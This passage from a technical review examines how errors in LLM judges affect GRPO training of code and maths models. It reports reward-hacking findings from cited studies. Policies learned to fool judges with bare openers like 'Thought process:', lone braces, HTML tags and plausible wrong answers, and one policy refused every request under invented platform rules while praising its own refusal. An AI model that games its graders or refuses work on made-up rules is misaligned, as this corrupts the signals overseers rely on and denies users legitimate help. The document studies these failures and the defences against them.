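When GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, it removes F, which had no effect on the expected update anyway. Dividing by the standard deviation does change the result. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that for large groups the expected advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by

$$\frac{T-F}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

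where q is the share of programs that the judge accepts. In the example q is 0.42 and the standard deviation is about 0.49. Correct programs get an average advantage of +0.97 and wrong ones −0.24, a difference of 1.22. A perfect judge would give them +2.0 and −0.5, a difference of 2.5. The useful part of the update therefore falls to 49% of its full size, rather than 60%. The judge's errors moved the acceptance rate closer to a half, where the standard deviation is largest.

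GRPO rescales the individual advantages, so they are about as large as before. The update contains about as much random variation as with a perfect judge, but only half the signal. Some of that variation comes from groups without any correct program, which make up 17% of groups when each group has eight programs and accuracy is 20%. A perfect judge would reject all eight programs, and the policy would learn nothing from them. In 94% of such groups, however, this judge accepts at least one program, and GRPO then reinforces a wrong program. The choice of wrong program is random, so these updates don't lower accuracy on average.

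Cai, Wang and colleagues point out that correcting the rewards for known error rates, by subtracting F and dividing by T − F, has no effect in GRPO, because its normalisation removes any constant added to the rewards and any constant that multiplies them. Their own corrections work only because they skip the division by the group's standard deviation.

Rad and colleagues also model how a policy changes over many steps. If p is the probability that the policy writes a wrong program for some problem, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation above, then in the simplest version of their model

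$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{T-F}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Whenever T is above F, p falls towards zero. Errors change how long this takes but not where the policy ends up, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". They estimate that training with a judge whose T − F is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. If the policy never writes a correct program, p stays at 1 however good the judge is.

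That conclusion depends on leaving the drift penalty out of the model. With the penalty included, training settles where the reward's pull towards correct code balances the penalty's pull towards the starting policy. A less accurate judge weakens the reward's pull, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy.

### Errors with a pattern

Now suppose that 10 of the 80 wrong programs contain a recognisable trick, such as a comment that calls the code correct, and that the judge accepts 9 of those 10 and 15 of the other 70. The false-positive rate is still 24 out of 80, or 30%, and every other summary figure is also unchanged. But programs with the trick get an average advantage of +0.97, the same as correct programs, while the other wrong programs get −0.42.

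Training makes both correct code and the trick more likely. If both grow in proportion, ordinary wrong programs disappear and the policy writes two correct programs for every one with the trick. Accuracy then stops at 67%, because the judge accepts 90% of both kinds and so rewards them equally. If the judge accepted 95% of programs with the trick, they would receive more reward on average than correct code and could eventually replace it. The trick may also be easier to learn, since the same comment works on every problem.

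To put this in the formula, let e(y) be the difference between a program's own chance of acceptance and the average for correct or wrong programs. The expected update becomes

$$(T-F)\,\mathbb{E}[c\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta] + \mathbb{E}[e\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta]$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues derive an equivalent extra term as a covariance, which is zero if the judge errs at fixed rates. Here e is +0.6 for programs with the trick, so the second term pushes the policy towards them.

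Random and systematic errors therefore need different remedies. Longer training, larger groups and repeated verdicts all average out random errors. If every wrong program had the same chance of acceptance, a majority vote over five independent verdicts would raise the judge's true-positive rate from 0.9 to 0.99 and lower its false-positive rate from 0.3 to 0.16. But the same vote would accept 99% of the programs that contain the trick, so more verdicts from one judge can make a systematic error worse. Fixing a systematic error requires removing the cue or adding a check that doesn't share the judge's weakness, such as a test.

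Cai, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on mathematics using a checker whose errors followed a pattern. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers, rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and always gave the same verdict on the same answer. Its acceptance rate for correct answers exceeded its rate for wrong ones by at least 35 percentage points in every format (T − F ≥ 0.35), so the fixed-rate theory predicts improvement. Instead, the model's average score on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after it.

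The pattern may not fully explain the damage, much of which may have come from how GRPO's normalisation handled these errors. The same model reached 31.2% and 31.9% with the two corrections that avoid dividing by the group's standard deviation. Those corrections use only average error rates, so they can't remove a pattern tied to format.

### The gap between pass rate and accuracy

The same two error rates determine how far the judge's pass rate is from the policy's true accuracy. If a is the accuracy, the judge accepts a share aT of all programs because they are correct and it recognises them, and another share (1 − a)F by mistake. Subtracting a gives

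$$\text{pass rate} - \text{accuracy} = (1-a)\,F - a\,(1-T)$$

The first term is the share of programs that are wrong but accepted by the judge, and the second is the share that are correct but rejected. In the example, the gap is 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22, the difference between the 42% pass rate and the 20% accuracy. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) uses this formula to show that the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of programs that are wrong. Judges can therefore overstate the results of weak policies by much more than those of strong ones.

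Zhou tested Qwen3-1.7B on LiveCodeBench as both policy and reference-free judge. Before any training against the judge, the model solved 30% of the problems and accepted 44.5% of its wrong programs. It approved about 58% of its programs overall, 27.5 points more than the share that were correct. These rates imply that it accepted about 88% of its correct programs (its true-positive rate).

If the judge's error rates stay fixed, the gap falls as the policy improves. For the judge in the example, the gap is 0.3 − 0.4a, where a is the policy's accuracy, so it reaches zero at 75% accuracy and is negative beyond that. If the pass rate and the gap both rise during training, the error rates must have changed, which can happen when a policy learns to exploit its judge.

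### Deliberately corrupted rewards for code

To test the fixed-rate theory, researchers can score code with real tests and then change some of the results at random. Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B this way on 10,239 Python problems. They used GRPO with groups of eight, no drift penalty and two passes through the data. The table shows the average over five runs on 594 other problems.

| True-positive rate | False-positive rate | T − F | pass@1 after training (%) |
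|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The untrained model solved about 12.8%. As predicted, performance improved when the value was above zero, barely changed at zero and collapsed below it. The collapse was surprisingly severe for a value of only −0.1, possibly because the worsening policy wrote longer answers, which hit the length limit and got no reward even if they were heading toward a correct solution.

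After two passes the noisy runs were still behind, and Rad and colleagues didn't train them long enough to find out whether they would catch up. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether errors only slow learning.

At the same T − F of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formula for the end of training, but that formula predicts the reverse, because in it wrong answers disappear faster when there are no false negatives. The formula for the advantage explains the result better. At the starting accuracy of about 13%, a judge whose only errors are false negatives accepts very few programs, so the standard deviation of the rewards is small and each accepted program gets a larger advantage. For groups of eight, the expected difference in advantage between correct and wrong programs is about 0.75 with only false negatives and 0.60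 with only false positives.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a much higher tolerance. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP problems with three tests each. The error rate was the share of 16-program groups in which they reversed every test result. The table shows the best average score on 90 other problems for each set of runs. The score is the percentage of tests passed, minus a penalty for answers without a proper code block.

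| Groups with reversed results | T − F | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 90.0 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 89.4 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 89.6 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 88.0 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 81.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 59.9 |

Comparing runs only at their highest scores can hide losses, so Plesner and colleagues also compared scores at two fixed times late in training. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average loss stayed below one point. But at 20%, the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from using only 90 problems.

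The errors in this experiment are easier to tolerate than a judge's would be, partly because they reverse the results of whole groups of programs. Reversing a whole group exactly reverses its advantages, so a 20% error rate leaves 60% of the average update, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does no extra damage. A real judge errs on individual programs. When Plesner and colleagues reversed individual results at a rate of 10%, Qwen3 8B's best score was 86.4, about three points lower than with whole groups. GLM4 9B's score fell similarly, from 90.0 to 86.6. These comparisons rest on only a few runs, and Plesner and colleagues don't report individual reversals at higher rates.

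One of the other two features is that the policy trained on each problem about 33 times, compared with twice in the experiment by Rad and colleagues, so the noisy runs had longer to catch up. The other is that Plesner and colleagues drew new errors at every pass, so a problem with reversed results in one pass usually had correct results in the next, whereas a judge's systematic errors would recur at every pass.

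They also tried replacing test execution with a prompted judge, which read the code and the tests and predicted whether each test would pass. With Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the policy's best score was 87.1, close to the 90.0 from running the tests. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, the best score was 70.4, and the score fell to 65.2 by the end of training. Both judges recognised over 90% of the passing results, but the smaller one was wrong more often when it predicted a pass. Each figure comes from a single run, and the judges saw different programs because each trained its own policy, so we can't tell from this comparison which kind of judge error caused the difference.

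A poor reward model's verdicts contain little signal, and correcting for its error rates can adjust the size of an update but can't recover the missing information. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) found that RM-Mistral-7B wrongly rewarded 53% of the bad programs for APPS problems and wrongly rejected 23.3% of the good ones. T − F, the difference between the rates at which it rewarded good and bad programs, was therefore about 0.24. Correcting for these error rates during training brought consistent but modest gains.

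### Errors in the reference

A wrong reference answer causes the same error on every pass through the training data. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied this kind of error using a reward with no judge. They found that at least 16% of the answers were right in a set of mathematics problems that earlier researchers had used as an example of training on entirely wrong answers. After they removed the right answers, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the rest scored 9 points lower on MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, than the same model trained on correct answers.

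Accuracy fell less when fewer answers were wrong, by 1.5% with a tenth wrong and by over 3% with half wrong. Several algorithms meant to cope with noise, including a correction by Cai, Wang and colleagues, did about as well as ordinary GRPO when half the answers were wrong. This fits the theory, because those corrections assume errors that don't depend on the problem.

Zhu and Kang then examined 600 coding problems from BIRD, a dataset where the model translates a question into a database query, and found errors in 372. Across five models, training on the original problems gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on corrected versions. A judge that compares programs with reference code would inherit errors like these.

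### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for true rewards. The fixed-rate theory doesn't explain this gain, because under it a policy should learn nothing about correctness from rewards unrelated to correctness. Random rewards often brought no gain for Llama3 or OLMo2 models.

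Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, which GRPO takes from PPO. With the typical upper limit of 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 10% gets no further upward push once it passes 12%. A token at 90% can never reach its upper limit, because that would be 108%. Clipping also limits how far each token is pushed down. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally often, so clipping favours likely tokens by limiting their decreases but not their increases.

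Clipping can therefore strengthen habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python-like code without running it, and this habit is associated with better answers. Under random rewards, its frequency rose from 65% to over 90%. A better prompt can achieve something similar without training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, by the same researchers, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt.

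Another explanation is memorisation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results to benchmark problems that were already in the model's training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes how random rewards could activate memorised answers. In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026), Chen, Li and colleagues agree that clipping makes the model more confident, but find that confidence alone isn't enough to improve it. They also argue that random rewards can help where memorisation isn't a factor.

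The evidence from code is mixed. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2.5-3B gained only 0.6 points when T equalled F. Plesner and colleagues reversed the results for half the groups, and Qwen3 8B still rose from 48.7 to 59.9. But they never reversed the penalty for leaving out a code block, so the policy could still learn to format its answers and finish them within the length limit.

An improvement over the untrained model is therefore weak evidence that a judge's verdicts taught the policy anything about correctness. The policy may have learned the expected format, learned to pass the compile check, or become more likely to do something it already did. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat a good prompt, which is easy to try. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and running controls with meaningless rewards.

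A suitable control for a reward that combines a judge with a compile check would shuffle the judge's verdicts among the compiling programs in each group and leave everything else unchanged. The judge would accept as many programs as before, but its verdicts would no longer depend on which programs were correct. TraceLift's saturated judge was accidentally close to such a control, and training with it brought no gain over tests alone.

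## What happens when the generator learns to please the judge?

A judge's false-positive rate is an average over a particular set of wrong programs. Training changes which wrong programs the policy writes, so the rate can rise even if the judge stays the same. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 9 of the 10 wrong programs that contained a trick and 15 of the other 70, a false-positive rate of 30%. If half of the policy's wrong programs contained the trick, the rate would be 56%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. Every update makes accepted programs more likely, which shifts the mix toward programs with the trick. A judge's error rate on ordinary programs therefore usually understates its error rate on programs from a policy that has trained against it.

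Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), using a "gold" reward model as a stand-in for the truth. As training went on, the reward from the model used in training kept rising, but the gold reward began to fall, a pattern researchers call overoptimisation.

### Training against a judge with no reference

Zhou's LiveCodeBench figures describe a judge before any training, but Zhou also trained policies against such judges. The main experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Qwen3-4B served as both the policy and the reference-free judge, a setup called self-play. In each round, the policy wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and the judge accepted or rejected each answer. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected answers to the same question, then trained the policy with direct preference optimisation (DPO),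 which makes the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one. A held-out check compared the policy's final answers with the known solutions, which neither the policy nor the judge saw.

During training, the share of answers the judge passed on 1,319 test questions rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while the share that were correct went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

Accuracy was this low because Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning and asked for a short answer in a fixed format, which left many wrong answers for training to make more convincing. When the policy reasoned at length, its accuracy started between 76% and 88%, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points. The experiment covered only mathematics and DPO, so it can't show how quickly the same thing would happen to a code policy trained with GRPO.

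To see what had changed, Zhou gave the original judge wrong answers from before and after training. On a subset of 128 questions, the share it accepted rose from 65% to 89%. In similar runs with larger models, the share rose from 44% to 93% for Qwen3-8B and from 60% to 89% for Qwen3-14B. The 8B judge thus went from accepting the smallest share of the three to accepting the largest. A low false-positive rate at the start may still help somewhat. Llama-3.1-8B accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers before training, and the same loop inflated its pass rate less.

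The new wrong answers were tidy and shorter on average than the old ones, and they contained arithmetic mistakes but no obvious formatting trick. The judge's true-positive rate had hardly changed, at about 96%, but T − F had fallen from 0.31 to 0.06, so its rewards barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

A control run used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that matched the known solution. In that run, the judge's pass rate tracked accuracy, which rose by about 3 points. The judge's reward, rather than DPO, therefore probably caused the inflation.

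Zhou repeated the experiment with five random seeds, using Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge. In three runs, the pass rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. In the other two, the pass rate didn't rise. The runs differed only in their random seed, so a single run without such a rise is weak evidence that a judge is safe to train against.

### Larger judges, other families and ensembles

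An obvious defence is to use a better judge, or one that doesn't share the policy's blind spots. Zhou gave the Qwen3-4B policy's answers to several other reference-free judges that weren't used in its training. The table shows one of the three runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after training (%) | T − F, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in training | 65.1 → 90.6 | 0.31 → 0.06 |
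| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 → 83.3 | 0.36 → 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 → 76.6 | 0.38 → 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 → 56.8 | 0.27 → 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 → 91.8 | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 43.8 → 55.2 | 0.31 → 0.09 |

Every judge became worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The policy had learned to write wrong answers that look right to language models in general. It can't have learned the particular weaknesses of Llama or Gemma, because it had never trained against them. Llama's false-positive rate rose least, but its true-positive rate also fell, from 75% to 65%.

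The ensemble in the last row accepts an answer only if all three judges do. If their mistakes were independent, it would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers after training. It accepted 55% in the run shown, little better than the 57% accepted by its strictest member, Llama, and it averaged 65% over the three runs. The judges tend to make the same mistakes because an answer that looks plausible to one usually looks plausible to the others. Majority votes and averages have the same problem, since every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer when it is more plausible.

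Zhou then used the ensemble as the training reward, and the share of wrong answers the ensemble accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which wasn't part of the ensemble, rose from 56% to 85%. By that measure, training against three judges at once produced more convincing mistakes than training against one. Using Llama alone as the training judge worked somewhat better than self-play, with a gap of 40 points between pass rate and accuracy, compared with about 61 for self-play on the same 128 questions.

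### Making the judge answer first

Zhou also changed what the judge does before it gives a verdict. One prompt told the judge to work out the solution itself and to reject the answer if uncertain, but the judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Another prompt required the judge to write "My answer:" followed by its own result before comparing the two answers, and to accept only a match. With this prompt, the judge accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. The judge could see the policy's answer under both prompts.

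A short argument explains why this can work. Suppose the judge's own answer doesn't depend on the policy's answer, and the judge accepts only an exact match. A wrong answer then passes only if the judge arrives at the same wrong answer by itself, which can't happen more often than the judge is wrong. If s is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the policy got wrong, the false-positive rate F obeys

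$$F \le 1 - s$$

Zhou calls this the independence bound. The judge solved 93% of these problems, so F could be at most 7% if the judge recalculated independently. The 71.9% under the first prompt is far above that limit, so the judge's supposed recalculation must have depended on the answer it was shown, which Zhou calls anchoring. The 1.2% is well below the limit because the judge's rare mistakes seldom matched the policy's.

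The conditions were favourable, though. The judge solved 93% of the problems, so its own answer was almost as good as a reference, while the policy, with its reasoning suppressed, solved about 20%. A policy as capable as its judge, particularly one built from the same model, would probably share more of the judge's mistakes, and the judge would accept them. Zhou notes that the method relies on the two models' errors being largely independent.

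Zhou also trained a policy on verdicts from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. This judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward prevented hacking but barely changed accuracy. Even rewards based on the known solutions had added only about 3 points, which suggests that the training was too short or too limited to teach much.

### Committing first on code

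An exact match works for a number, but two correct programs rarely match. A judge that writes its own program first must then decide whether the policy's program does the same thing, and it can get that comparison wrong even when its own program is right. If m is the chance that it mistakes a wrong program for an equivalent of its own correct one, the same argument gives a weaker limit:

$$F \le (1-s) + s\,m$$

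A judge that solves 70% of the problems and misses 30% of the differences between its own solution and the generated program could accept up to 51% of wrong programs. In the odd-number problem, the judge might write a correct loop and then compare it with the program that uses `math.fmod`. The two look equivalent unless the judge works out that `math.fmod(-3, 2)` is −1. The judge might also reject a correct program because its structure is unfamiliar and it doesn't look equivalent to the judge's own.

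Zhou tested this on code without training any policy. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent LiveCodeBench problems, and a reference-free judge chose one it accepted. This is best-of-N selection, a simple way to see what happens when a system optimises for a judge's approval. Hidden tests showed whether the chosen program was correct.

When Qwen3-1.7B judged its own programs, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the tests. When one program was chosen from 16, the gap grew to 59 points. The judge accepted nearly 90% of the chosen programs, but the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. The small gain may partly reflect the problems rather than the judge, because no choice could have helped if the policy got all 16 programs right or all 16 wrong.

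The table shows the gap in percentage points when each judge chose from the same 16 programs per problem. Zhou did not report every combination.

| Judge | Verdict straight away | Own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | – | 30.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 22.5 |

Committing to its own solution first made the 1.7B judge worse, which fits the argument, since most of its solutions were wrong. It helped the 8B judge, but even the 14B judge overstated success by more than 22 points. Requiring a full runnable program instead of a sketch of the algorithm gave similar results. The same technique had almost eliminated false positives on GSM8K. A judge that could run both programs on the same inputs would avoid much of the difficulty of comparing them, but it would need a sandbox, and the set-up would then be close to an execution reward.

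The wording of the prompt also had a large effect on how this set of programs was judged. The share of programs that Llama-3.1-8B accepted was 11 points below the true share of correct programs with a strict prompt, and 72 points above it with a more lenient one.

Different models tended to accept the same wrong programs. Before any selection, Qwen3-1.7B accepted 44.5% of its own wrong programs, Gemma-3-12B accepted 60.0% of them and Qwen3-8B accepted 25.7%. All three accepted 16.4%, more than twice the share expected if their mistakes were independent. A policy trained against this ensemble would therefore start out writing some wrong programs that earn the full reward, and training could make them more common.

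### Does a reference protect the judge?

Policies have learned to exploit judges even when the prompt includes the correct answer, which should make a judge much harder to mislead. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared the policy's answers with reference answers. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and consisted only of openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", but the judge kept marking them correct.

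The researchers then submitted such openers as complete answers to a range of judges. On a set of general questions, Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" 67% of the time, GPT-4o 29% and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.5%. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B accepted it only 12% of the time, so a larger judge isn't necessarily safer. Having the judges reason step by step or taking majority votes didn't reliably help and sometimes made things worse.

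Leaving the question out of the judge's prompt helped considerably. A code judge with reference code could also leave out the question and compare only the two programs. Zhao, Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned judges on 20,000 extra examples, each containing only the first sentence of an answer and the label "wrong". These judges rejected nearly all the empty openers and still agreed closely with human verdicts. This training protects against a known kind of trick, but a policy may find a different one.

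Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO. A set of rules first compared each answer with the reference, and a judge rechecked the answers they rejected. With an off-the-shelf 1.5B judge, the policy averaged 57.3% on six benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for the rules alone. The researchers then fine-tuned that judge, which raised its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. After about 450 iterations of training against the improved judge, the rewards it gave surged, while rewards from GPT-4o, used as an independent check, fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single "{" or long stretches of gibberish.

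Huang and colleagues had better results with xVerify, a judge trained to give a verdict without writing out its reasoning. In training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. They suggest that written reasoning gives an answer more chance to influence the judge. They also found that Qwen2.5-72B accepted bare symbols only 0.4% of the time. Zhao, Liu and colleagues found that the same model accepted a lone colon on 49% of the general questions. The questions and prompts differed, so a judge that is safe in one set-up may not be safe in another.

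### Which weakness does the policy find?

A judge may have many weaknesses, but training can reinforce only the ones that the policy happens to try. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turn this into a prediction. If the policy writes N answers per training step, a share p̂ of them follow some pattern, and the judge accepts that pattern at rate F, then the expected number of rewarded answers with the pattern is

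$$\text{exposure} = N\,\hat{p}\,F$$

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of answers and gets past the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 6 times per step. A pattern that appears in 0.3% of answers and gets past the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 0.7 times per step. The policy is likely to learn the common pattern first, even though the judge misses the rarer one more often.

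Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-1.5B as the policy, GRPO, and judges that saw the reference answer. They studied 14 patterns, including "{", "Thought process:" and plain claims that the answer is correct. The untrained policy produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers, so the researchers fine-tuned it to produce them at different frequencies. The policy learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 33 main runs with planted patterns. In all 12, the pattern with the highest exposure took over first. The judge's acceptance rate alone predicted that pattern in only six.

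This helps explain why the more accurate judge did worse. When Lyu and colleagues tested the same two judges on ordinary answers, the fine-tuned one was right 97.9% of the time and the original 93.3%. But the fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. Ordinary test sets contain hardly any answers like "{", so a judge's accuracy on them doesn't reflect this weakness.

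The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, where it was right about 17% of the time before training. On these problems, a trick that the judge accepts is often one of the few rewarded answers in its group, so GRPO gives it an advantage of about 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems, where most of the group earns a reward, the advantage is only 0.7 to 0.8.

A trick spreads only while the judge accepts it more often than the other answers in the group. Once it fills most of the answers, the average acceptance rate is close to its own, and a trick that the judge accepts even more often can replace it, as happened in several runs. When a rule blocked the winning trick, another took over, usually 10 or 20 steps later than before.

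When the researchers didn't plant any patterns, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. This is only partly reassuring, because the 7B policy that Huang and colleagues trained learned the "{" exploit without help in a longer run.

### Limiting how the policy changes

A developer can restrict the policy's training instead of improving the judge, usually with a KL penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) propose an alternative. They argue that many exploits depend on exact details, such as a particular arrangement of brackets, and stop working after a small change. A correct answer usually stays correct when its wording changes slightly. Exploits should therefore correspond to sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change to the policy's parameters greatly reduces the reward,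 and good answers should correspond to flatter regions.

Their method subtracts a penalty for steepness:

$$\max_\theta \; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

J is the expected reward from the judge, its gradient ∇J measures how fast that reward changes with the parameters, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, the method calculates the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, and calculates it again on the same answers. The difference between the two gradients indicates how to make the region flatter. In one mathematics run, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds it took to generate the answers.

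They trained two policies on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received the problem, the true answer and the policy's full response, and output a score from 1 to 5. The table shows percentage accuracy on test questions.

| Reward and restriction | 0.5B policy | 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge, no restriction | 20.7 | 1.9 |
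| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge, gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Rule that checks the answer, no restriction | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| Rule that checks the answer, gradient regularisation | 56.2 | 75.7 |

Without any restriction, the 1.5B policy lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems, even though the judge had the correct answer to every problem. The policies learned to add brackets and HTML tags, which raised the scores the judge gave them. The 0.5B policy also exploited the judge, but it still ended far above its starting accuracy of 3%, so comparing it with the untrained model would have hidden the problem.

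Gradient regularisation worked better than the KL penalty at both sizes, but the regularised policies still finished 5 to 11 points behind those trained with the rule and no restriction. The 0.5B results are averages of three runs, while the 1.5B results come from single runs. The mathematical argument assumes that the policy's outputs vary continuously, but text is discrete. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour a wrong answer if the judge rewards it across a broad, flat region. A comment that raises the judge's score for almost any program might be an exploit of that kind.

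### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that thinks for longer may be harder for a policy to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on general instructions, such as requests for essays, where no program can check the answer. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, served as the gold judge and scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to predict those scores, then used GRPO to train policies against these smaller judges, none of which saw a reference answer.

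The table compares some of these judges. Agreement with the gold judge is on a scale where 100 means identical scores.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores late in the policy's training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with scoring guidelines | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on scores only | 86.0 | Stayed low or fell |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Rose |
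| 8B, reasoning, trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Rose |

Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning eventually exploited it. Larger judges only delayed this, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14B judge did, but training against it led to a very different outcome. As with the mathematics judges, accuracy on a fixed test set predicted training outcomes poorly.

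When Liu and colleagues read the answers behind the rising scores, they found that one policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, had learned to refuse every request. It wrote that the platform's rules forbade the task, made up a rule to match, inserted a marker to suggest that the response had ended, and then added a note praising the refusal. It did this in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. The gold judge still gave such answers high scores after the researchers rewrote its prompt to warn against the trick. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark that used GPT-4.1 as its judge, this policy beat the baseline model about 90% of the time.

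Reasoning therefore made the judge harder to exploit without making it safe. The policies made slow progress for 700 to 1,000 steps, then found a strategy that also worked on much stronger judges. This happened only with judges trained on the gold judge's reasoning, possibly because they had learned some of its weaknesses.

Reasoning is more useful to a judge with no reference answer, because that judge has more to work out. Huang and colleagues' most robust judge wrote no reasoning, in apparent conflict with these findings, but it had a reference answer and only needed to compare two short results. What the judge reasons about also matters. Zhou's judge did badly when its reasoning started from the policy's answer and well when it had to produce its own answer first.

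### The evidence on code

No known experiment shows a code-writing policy learning to exploit a judge of correctness while training against it. One may exist, but for now the evidence for this kind of exploitation comes mainly from mathematics and general instruction tasks. Code policies can exploit a poor reward, though. CCrepairBench's model learned to delete code when the reward checked only whether the code compiled.

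Two results come close to showing a generator exploiting its judge. When Plesner and colleagues replaced test execution with a small judge, the policy's score on real tests fell towards the end of training. This is consistent with overoptimisation, but it was a single run, and nobody has shown which errors the policy learned. Fetanat compared a base model with two trained versions, one rewarded by tests and the other by a strong AI judge. Both trained versions wrote many programs with invalid syntax, and a judge still scored them highly. The version trained on tests had the same fault, so exploiting a judge can't be the whole explanation. Records of the original model files are also missing, and Fetanat doesn't claim to have found reward hacking.

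A compile check would stop some of the tricks that worked in mathematics, since neither "{" nor "Thought process:" is valid Python. But "Solution" does parse, and so does a file containing only a comment, so the check should also confirm that the required function exists. Even then, it would not catch the kind of tidy, plausible but wrong answer that Zhou's policy learned to write. The remainder bug is an example in code. A reference answer would help less than it does in mathematics, because the judge can't just compare two final results.

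Some exploits might do little damage. In the experiment by Moon and colleagues, the comment "correct code" made GPT-4o more lenient. If every program included that comment, the judge would pass too many programs but could still rank them almost as well as before. Plausible bugs are more dangerous, because the judge rewards them in place of correct code.

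## When does judge feedback produce more correct programs?

Researchers can test whether a judge's feedback makes programs more correct by training one copy of a policy on the judge's scores and another on test results, then running both copies' programs on tests that were not used in training. Few experiments on code make this comparison. For instance, RLCF made CodeT5's programs correct more often, but Jain and colleagues compared it with compile checks and ordinary training rather than test results, because they meant it for code without tests.

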